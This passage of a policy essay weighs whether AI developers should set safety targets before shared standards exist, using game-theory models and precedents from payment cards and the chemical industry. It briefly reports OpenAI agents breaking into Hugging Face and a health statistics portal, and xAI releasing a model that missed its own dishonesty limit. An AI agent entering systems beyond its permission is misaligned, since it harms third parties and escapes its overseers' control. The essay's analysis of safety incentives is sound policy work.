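Lawmakers then postponed the law's duties because the standards were not ready. The duties were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. This rewarded companies that had done nothing, because those that had prepared for the first date paid for their preparations well before their competitors had to. People whose job applications go through these systems will wait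 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

These duties mostly concern how companies use AI in particular settings, not the catastrophic risks that frontier developers' frameworks address, so the case is only a guide to how long such work takes. The EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models took much less time. Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, and the Commission published it a little over nine months later, in July 2025. But the Code lets each company define its own risk tiers, so its drafters did not have to get companies to agree on a limit.

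### How many models come out in the meantime

xAI published safety reports for five main versions of Grok between August 2025 and August 2026, or one every three months on average. At that rate a developer would release about 12 models in the three years that ISO usually needs. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), pointed to near weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He meant this as evidence of healthy competition. Many of those releases are presumably minor, so xAI's three months is a better guide to how often a developer's main model changes.

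What models can do also changes quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex never completed the simulated network attack, but Mythos Preview, which came about two months later, completed it more often than not. If a committee had begun voting on whether to write a cyber standard the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the 12-week vote would still have been open when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

This is a serious problem for a standard that names a particular test and pass mark, but less serious for one that specifies how developers must test and report. A committee could set the rules for testing and reporting, which change slowly, and let a smaller group update the list of tests every few months.

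### What a firm saves by waiting

Companies that wait for a shared standard can avoid paying for the same work twice. If a developer spends a year building its own simulated network and the standard then requires the version from the UK's AI Security Institute, much of that work is wasted. If five developers do this, the industry has paid for five networks when it needed only one. This matters most to small developers, for whom designing a good test takes a large share of the safety budget.

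A firm that waits is also free to choose a better measure when one appears. Once engineers have tuned their filters to a test and managers have reported progress on it for two years, they are reluctant to give it up, even if it turns out to be poor. They may also fight for it in negotiations over a shared standard. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. He linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to the internet's commercialisation, which gave participants more at stake in the details. If each AI developer arrives with an expensive test of its own, a committee will probably need longer to choose one.

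A shared standard also lets outsiders compare results across firms, which no firm can arrange alone, and it places the same burden on rivals. These are good reasons for a developer to want a standard, but weaker reasons to wait for one before acting, since a firm that sets its own target in January can still adopt the common one in December. Acting early does risk wasted work and getting stuck with a bad measure, but those risks mostly count against investing heavily in one particular number. They give a firm little reason to delay testing its models or recording near misses, because it would need that information under almost any standard.

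### Why every firm may wait for another to move

Firms can also fail to agree on a standard that would benefit all of them. *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, explains how with a theoretical model. In the model, all the firms use an old technology and can switch to a new one, and a technology is worth more to each firm if other firms use it too.

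If every firm knows that all the others would prefer to switch to the new technology together, they all switch, because the first firm can work out that the rest will follow. They may fail to switch when they are unsure what their rivals want. A very keen firm will switch even if nobody follows, and a firm that dislikes the new technology will never switch. A moderately keen firm would follow a rival but doesn't want to risk switching alone. If all the firms are moderately keen, none of them switches, although they would all gain if they switched together. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia.

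Suppose two AI developers would each gain 4 from using the same safety test, because customers could compare their results and auditors would need to learn only one method. A developer that adopts the test alone loses 3. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will follow, adopting the test is worth

0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2

on average, so it waits. The other developer makes the same calculation and also waits, and each misses out on 4. Either would have moved if it had thought the chance was above about 43 per cent.

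The developers in this example could solve the problem by talking, since each could say that it would follow. But Farrell and Saloner found that communication can make inertia worse when firms want different things. A keen firm might switch in the hope that a reluctant rival will follow, but it is less likely to do so if the rival has already said it opposes the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said publicly that they want common standards, so uncertainty about whether the others want them can explain only part of the delay. They may still disagree about what a standard should contain. Safety targets also differ from the technologies in the paper. A firm that would benefit from a compatible technology wants to switch once its rivals have, whereas a developer may profit by staying out of a shared standard while its rivals pay for stronger safeguards.

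### When is acting first worth the cost?

A firm can use a simple calculation to compare setting its own target now with waiting for a shared standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that the firm's target would prevent $2 million of harm a month until the standard arrives. Setting it now costs $10 million more than waiting, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the standard will differ enough from the firm's approach to require $20 million of rework.

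The expected cost of acting first is 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. At 2 a month, the firm prevents that much harm in 11 months. Acting first therefore pays if the standard is more than 11 months away. In general,

break-even wait = (extra cost + chance of rework × cost of rework) ÷ harm prevented per month

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Break-even wait |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| Chance of rework falls to 20 per cent | 7 months |
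| Chance of rework rises to 90 per cent | 14 months |
| Rework costs 5 | 6.5 months |
| Target prevents harm worth 4 a month | 5.5 months |
| Target prevents harm worth 1 a month | 22 months |
| Harm prevented starts at 2 and grows by 10 per cent a month | About 8 months |

A provisional target can reduce the cost of rework. If a firm keeps its raw test results and writes its software so engineers can change the limit without rebuilding the filters, that cost might fall from 20 to 5.

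The firm knows its own engineering costs fairly well and can estimate the chance of rework from drafts of the standard, if there are any. The harm its target would prevent is much harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cybercrime rests on a total that could plausibly range from a fifth of the central estimate to double it. If the figure of 2 a month were equally uncertain, it could be from 0.4 to 4, and the break-even wait could be from 5.5 to 55 months. A target built on a poor indicator might prevent almost no harm, and then no delay would be long enough to justify it.

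The arrival date is also hard to predict, and a firm that plans for the most likely date can make the wrong choice. Suppose a standard has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in six months and a 40 per cent chance of taking 36. Acting first costs 22 in both cases, and prevents harm worth 12 if the standard takes six months or 72 if it takes 36. The firm will probably lose by acting first, but the average wait is 18 months, and the average net gain is 14. If the standard never arrives, the firm never has to redo its work, and acting first breaks even after five months.

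The calculation counts harm to everyone, but the firm pays the costs and other people suffer most of the harm. Suppose the firm would bear only a quarter of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. The target then prevents harm worth only 0.5 a month to the firm, and the break-even wait is 44 months. A firm that considered only its own accounts would wait for a standard three years away, although the public would be much better off if it acted. Legislators therefore have a good reason to make waiting more expensive, for example through liability, even if they can't yet write the standard.

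### The planned industry body

The most concrete plan for a shared standard comes from the developers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before public release. He wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the organisation could hire good researchers and pay for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

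The companies first sought a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that the effort stalled because too few people in the Trump administration supported a draft executive order. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

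In late September the body was still only a plan. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, but it did not announce a launch. The name and launch date come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan's outlet had not verified them independently. A firm deciding what to do in December 2026 should therefore not count on the body existing, let alone on a standard from it.

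The plan is modeled on FINRA, which depends on the government for much of its power. US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked the new body's standard could leave and keep selling its models. Stan's report doesn't specify any enforcement powers for the body.

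The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry organisation whose members include all three companies, could do some of this work. It lists identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards among its core tasks. A new body would add something if it tested models itself or refused to certify weak auditors, but it would largely repeat the Forum's work if it only published guidance.

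If the new body did launch in January 2027 and wrote its first standard as quickly as the EU's experts wrote the Code of Practice, the standard would arrive around October, about ten months after December 2026. With the invented figures above, waiting would then be slightly better than acting first. If the launch or the drafting ran more than about a month late, acting first would be better.

### The antitrust dispute

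Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If several developers agreed to release models more slowly for safety reasons, the agreement could look much like a cartel restricting supply. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in September 2026 for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions.

Ferguson responded that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors and the exemption to avoid competing with each other. His reported remarks did not oppose the planned standards body.

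The companies may not need an antitrust waiver to write a safety standard. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the three companies could discuss safety without one. Several antitrust experts pointed out that US authorities had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. An agreement on how to test models is easier to defend than one on when to release them, because each company can still compete freely once its model has passed the tests.

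Firms sometimes use standards to keep out rivals. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by four votes. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel companies' conduct was not immune from antitrust law, even though they had followed the association's rules.

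Smaller developers' distrust of the three companies' plan therefore matters. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a small group of companies writing them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes a similar argument from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology. He wrote that compliance costs are fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", and that such rules do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

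Sacks was criticising Amodei's proposals for legislation, but the point applies equally to a standard. Testing that cost $5 million would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. A standard can avoid most of this problem by covering only the most capable models, as California's law roughly does with its thresholds for revenue and computing power. Exempting smaller models carries some risk, because users can download some of them and remove their safeguards. Letting smaller developers and outside researchers vote on the standard would be a better answer to Gomez, although it would probably slow the work down.

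### What governments have promised

Governments could provide a standard that developers can't withdraw from, but so far they have mostly announced intentions. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 as a continuation of self-regulation. According to CNA, the companies agreed at a December meeting with officials to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance. They also promised to announce a process for monitoring whether their models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Each board will review its own company, and the White House's summary of the meeting mentions no common test.

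The "Paris call" is closer to a shared standard because its signatories promised to develop one together, but they haven't done so yet. A signatory that waits for it could wait for years and still face large competitors, such as Google and Meta, that the standard doesn't bind.

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government promised a law requiring frontier AI companies operating there to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has published no draft legislation, start date or thresholds for which companies the law would cover. The duties also include publishing a safety framework, so the law may end up enforcing firms' own frameworks, as California's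 does.

Piper Alderman, a law firm, also noted that the announcement did not include limits on how authorities may use what companies disclose in incident reports. Without such limits, a company may fear that an honest report will be used against it. However, the government's review of how an OpenAI agent got into a health statistics portal recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and the government has accepted the review's recommendations.

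Ya Libnan reported that the United States still had no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Amodei has since outlined possible federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and says there that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. A developer that waits for a government standard therefore can't know when one will arrive in the United States or Australia. But it can start early on independent evaluation and incident reporting with little risk of having to undo the work, because both appear in Australia's plan and in the plan for the industry body.

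### How the card companies merged their rules

Payment card companies set their own security rules before they agreed on a shared standard. Around 2000, as shopping moved online, thieves began stealing card numbers in bulk from shops' computers. From 2001, Visa required merchants to follow its Cardholder Information Security Program. Mastercard had its Site Data Protection programme, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB had their own rules.

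The programmes had much the same purpose but differed in their requirements and in how merchants had to prove compliance. A shop that accepted all five brands could have to satisfy five sets of rules for one computer system. It might pay for overlapping assessments and fill in several questionnaires about the same firewall. The total cost is hard to establish because merchants did not report this spending separately. Security probably suffered too, since employees who had to document the same firewall again had less time to fix problems.

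In December 2004 the card brands aligned their requirements in the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Its 12 requirements closely followed the 12 in Visa's programme. They include maintaining a firewall, encrypting card data sent over public networks and restricting who can see it. The standard also kept the regular scans for security weaknesses that Mastercard had emphasised. In 2006 the five brands set up a council to maintain the standard, but each kept its own compliance programme, with its own deadlines and penalties.

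Visa's early start gave merchants about three and a half years of protection they would not have had if every brand had waited. Merchants that already followed Visa's rules also had less to redo, because they had done most of what the new standard required. In the calculation above, reducing the chance of rework from 60 to 20 per cent shortens the break-even wait from 11 months to seven. An AI developer would benefit in the same way if its own test became the basis of the common one, but it can't know in advance that the others will choose its test.

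The card companies had an easier task than AI developers in one respect, because they were writing rules for merchants rather than for themselves. A strict rule cost Visa little, and Visa could enforce it through its contracts with the banks that handle merchants' card payments. The card companies also agreed on precautions rather than a measured result such as a maximum number of stolen cards. In 2005 CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, disclosed a breach that had exposed as many as 40 million accounts, although an assessor had found it compliant with Visa's programme the year before.

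## How competition changes a firm's choice

Unlike the card companies, AI developers would have to follow the rules they wrote while competing for the same customers. A developer that holds itself to a safety target may lose business to a rival that doesn't. Whether it can afford to adopt a target before its rivals do depends largely on how much business it would lose.

### Two firms and one target

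Suppose two developers share a market worth 10 a year (all figures here are invented). Keeping a safety target costs a firm 1, and dropping it raises the firm's chance of a serious accident that year from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. An accident at either firm costs each of them 10, because customers and officials lose trust in the whole industry. For simplicity, the chance of an accident is the sum of the two firms' risks. If both firms make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one keeps the target, it releases its models later and gets only 3 of the 10.

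If both firms keep to the target, each sells 5, pays 1 to meet it and expects to lose 0.4 to accidents (4 per cent of 10), which leaves 3.6. If neither does, each sells 5 and expects to lose 4, which leaves 1. If only one does, the combined risk is 22 per cent and each expects to lose 2.2. The careful firm sells 3 and ends up with 3 − 1 − 2.2 = −0.2, while its rival sells 7 and ends up with 7 − 2.2 = 4.8.

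| What the firm earns | Rival holds the target | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds the target | 3.6 | −0.2 |
| Firm drops it | 4.8 | 1 |

A firm earns 1.2 more by dropping the target, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3.6 each if both had kept it.

A firm with no competitors would keep the target, because it costs 1 and saves the firm 1.8 in expected accident losses. A firm with a rival would also lose 2 in sales to that rival, so it does better without the target. The public has reason to care about the resulting extra risk, but not about which firm makes those sales.

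If the careful firm kept more of its customers, it would choose differently. If it keeps sales of *k* when it alone holds the target, it earns *k* − 3.2. Dropping the target would earn it 1, so holding is better once *k* is above 4.2. The same threshold applies to a firm whose rival already holds the target, because dropping it would earn 7.8 − *k* and holding it earns 3.6. Above that threshold, both firms hold the target without any agreement. A firm that starts with sales of 5 can therefore lose up to 0.8, or 16 per cent of its sales, before holding the target earns less than dropping it.

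### A promise to match the rival

Even when a firm that holds the target alone keeps only 3, one firm can change the outcome with a promise. Suppose firm A commits to holding the target for as long as firm B does, and each can check what the other is doing. If B drops the target, A will too, so B would earn 1 instead of 4.8. B earns 3.6 by holding, so it holds. A risks little, because if B drops the target anyway, A drops it too and earns 1 instead of the −0.2 it would earn by holding alone.

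Both firms could make this promise and keep it while each waits for the other to start. To avoid this, they need to agree on a date when both begin.

The promise also depends on A finding out fairly quickly if B cheats. Suppose B secretly drops the target at the start of the year, and A drops it too when it finds out some months later. B earns at a rate of 4.8 a year until then and 1 a year afterwards. Over a single year, B gains from cheating only if it can hide it for more than about eight months. If the firms expect to compete for several years, B would have to hide it for longer. But if B thinks one big release will decide the market within six months, it has a strong incentive to cheat.

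An unlucky result can also look like cheating. Suppose the target is no more than five successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, and a firm's true rate is exactly five. A test of 1,000 attempts will produce more than five successes nearly 40 per cent of the time. A rival that dropped its own target at the first bad result would often end an agreement that both firms were keeping. The firms would do better to agree in advance on more attempts, or on a margin for chance.

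### The race to build the first powerful AI

In the example, both firms stay in business whatever happens. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only one can win.

Each team starts with a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Because safety slows a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

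Armstrong and colleagues model teams that each value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How a team values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers work out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The model covers three cases. In the first, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team's capability is public. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas for some sample values.

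| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, neither team knows anything, and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 per cent, but one in ten of its wins would be a disaster. Its chance of winning without a disaster would fall slightly, from 50 to about 49 per cent, so it has no reason to reduce safety.

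Now suppose both teams know that one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.2. That would give the weaker team nearly a 20 per cent chance of success, whereas losing gives it zero. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, where the weaker team would have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. The leader then wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a smaller lead would force it to cut safety further.

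When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks because they know they are weak. The worst outcomes then happen only if every team is weak, since a strong team would win and could be careful. This is why public information is usually more dangerous than private information when capability matters a great deal. In the third row, which is an exception, there is less enmity and less difference in capability, and publishing everything is safer than leaving each team to guess about the others.

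This result is in tension with the idea that developers should all publish how their models do on the same simulated attack, because rivals can use the scores to judge how close the race is. But withholding a released model's scores would hide little, since anyone with access to the model can test it. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive. Armstrong and colleagues also looked only at knowledge of capability, whereas a firm that promises to match its rival's safety has to know how safe the rival is. They acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

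The model leaves out a lot. Its teams choose once, cannot make promises, and get nothing for coming second, whereas several AI developers sell competing systems and release new ones every few months. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested that developers would need some kinds of safety just to make their systems work in the real world. If so, cutting safety would not always make a team faster. This objection is fair for ordinary reliability, but a very reliable system can still help someone attack a network.

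*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues, 2022) adds promises to this kind of race. Developers could act independently or sign a binding agreement to act safely, and only signatories that broke the agreement faced a penalty. This led to good outcomes for society in all the short races studied, whether other developers or an institution imposed the penalty. Punishing every risky developer did worse in some cases, because it also slowed down races in which the benefits of speed outweighed the danger.

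In the two-firm example, a penalty of more than 1.2 would be enough to deter a firm from breaking a signed pledge. But someone must be able to impose the penalty, and a firm that never signs can take its rivals' customers without facing it.

### What a careful firm loses, and what it might gain

How much business a careful firm loses depends first on whether its safety target benefits its customers. If a coding agent deletes files or ignores instructions, the company using it suffers and may switch to a safer product. The only firm with a target for such failures might therefore keep more than half the market. A filter against biological weapons, by contrast, mainly protects people who aren't the developer's customers, and customers may notice it only when it blocks a legitimate question. Customers also need to know which product is safer, which is hard until developers publish results from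 a common test.

Liability can give a firm reason to keep to its safety target even when doing so loses sales. In the example, an accident costs the firm that causes it 10. If courts added damages of more than about 6.7, a firm would keep to the target even if doing so alone left it with only 3 of the market, because the lower risk would save it more than the 3 it gives up in sales and costs. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the damages would have to be twice as large. But a firm can't pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount don't deter it further.

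An insurer could make the firm pay this cost before an accident happens. If it covered damages of 6.7, it would expect to pay out 1.2 more a year for a firm without the target (18 per cent of 6.7), and could charge that much more. But the insurer needs a way to tell careful firms from careless ones, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. If it charged both the same, insurance would make things worse, because the careless firm would no longer bear the cost of its own accidents.

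A developer that drops its safety targets could also lose researchers it finds hard to replace. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic. However, a single well-known departure is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Reputation is more complicated because firms in an industry partly share one. In the example, when a rival drops its target, the careful firm loses sales and its expected accident losses rise by 1.8. The careful firm therefore has a reason to help its rivals become safer, and even to help pay for it.

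### Zuckerberg's case for leaving it to each firm

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks competition and liability already give each AI company enough reason to act on safety on its own. On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, Zuckerberg wrote, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Alignment here means making a model do what its developers and users intend. In the example, his view implies that the careful firm would keep well over 4.2 and might even gain customers.

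Zuckerberg's main evidence was Meta's own conduct. He wrote that Meta had held back its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safer and more secure, without first asking its rivals to do the same (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown*, 2026). He added that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other companies could simply do the same.

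Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a similar view. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown would probably hurt its business.

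Meta's delay of Muse and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence that a large developer will sometimes hold back alone, without waiting for a shared standard. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late AI product costs it less than it would cost a company that sells little else. Zuckerberg's reported remarks also don't include a figure that Muse had to reach, so it is hard to know how demanding Meta was.

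A few weeks before his post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states, which alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The sum supports his claim that liability can be "significant", but the settlement came many years after Meta had built the products. If the states were right, the prospect of having to pay did not prevent the harm.

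The incentives are also stronger for some dangers than for others. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model had missed the company's own limit on dishonesty, so concern about customers and courts was not enough to make xAI wait. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm fell first on another company. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for failures that customers notice, and weakest for severe harm to strangers that is hard to trace to one model.

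His reported words were about the pace of development, though ETV Bharat describes him as also rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards. The case against slowing development is stronger than the case against a common minimum standard. If competition already pushes every developer above a reasonable minimum, meeting the standard will add little expense beyond the testing. A badly designed standard could still burden small firms or entrench a poor test, but that is a reason to design it well.

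### The chemical industry's shared reputation

The chemical industry is a better test than any single company's conduct because researchers could compare hundreds of firms over many years. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged reputations far beyond Union Carbide's. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Except near the plants, the public did not distinguish one company from another.

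The US industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt it. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

The codes did not set levels of performance. Members had to keep reducing waste and pollution, for example, but each set its own target and chose how to reach it. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

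A firm could free-ride on this programme in two ways. It could stay out and still benefit if the industry's reputation improved, or it could join to look responsible and do very little. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes a related problem, adverse selection, in which the firms most eager to join are those with the most to hide.

### Did members clean up faster?

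King and Lenox compared members of the programme with non-members using official reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms; 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Firms with dirtier plants, large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join. King and Lenox measured how well known a name was by asking business students whether they recognised it. The pattern fits the idea that a firm with more reputation to lose has more reason to care about the whole industry.

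Members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The gap was smaller in data on individual plants, where the rate rose by about 13 points for non-members' plants and 6 for members'. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing outside attention to firms that had stayed out.

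The evidence that membership itself slowed firms down is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members since 1990 was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left in that period, so this comparison rested on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, or had fewer cheap improvements left to make. The safest conclusion is that members did no better than other firms, during years when the industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half.

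In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for firms choosing whether to join a self-regulation programme. In an earlier draft, they also criticised the output data that King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their method relies on a factor that affects whether a firm joins but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed there. Researchers can estimate the effect of membership by comparing many such plants with similar ones outside the programme. The method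 fails if cleaning up one plant also makes it cheaper to clean up the others.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, applied this to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The draft had found a smaller increase of 7 to 9 per cent, on a somewhat different measure and only in some versions of the analysis. The exact size of the increase is therefore doubtful, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

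### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of them per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent.

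Members' plants had more such accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit comes entirely from comparing members' plants with how they would have fared outside the programme. To estimate that, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a rule on hazardous air pollutants. Firms that had to cut those pollutants by law could join Responsible Care at little extra cost, and the cuts themselves should not affect explosions or falls.

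There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports results that are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent. It also estimates that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants, but 6.70 of the kinds that the codes were meant to prevent. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, because it counts only some of the same accidents. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which is more believable and would still be a worthwhile improvement.

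If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely explanation is that firms and their workers benefit more from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a firm with fewer accidents saves on liability and insurance. It can also prevent many accidents fairly cheaply by getting senior managers to look closely for errors, and workers have an obvious interest in helping. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment. The law also did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

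As in the two-firm example, firms did more about the danger when the saving was large and the cost was small, without anyone threatening to expel them. An AI developer probably has similar reasons to stop its agents from damaging customers' data. It has weaker reasons to pay for a filter that protects strangers and slows down a release.

### What outside checks added

Early on, outsiders found it hard to learn whether members were keeping their promises. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded and only 17 per cent of those, or about one in ten of all the plants called, answered every question. In 1996 the association began having companies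 in the industry review each other's management systems. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to give the information.

The association then changed the programme. Yosie, who defended the programme against the criticism from Lenox's research, said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member also had to have an independent auditor certify its system.

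Two studies found no clear improvement from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no statistically detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 plants. An earlier draft of the second paper also found that membership itself no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010. The early benefit may have faded, or other firms may have caught up.

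A likely reason is that the auditors certified how a firm managed safety, while the programme still set no common target for pollution or accidents. A firm with modest targets could therefore pass if its procedures were in order. Gallagher has the same worry about audits of AI developers' frameworks.

American nuclear power companies had more success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed the institute. Twice the institute passed its findings about a plant to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Regulation also limited competition between the power companies,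 so a company that spent more on safety risked losing less business to its competitors.

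## Targets that depend on what rivals do

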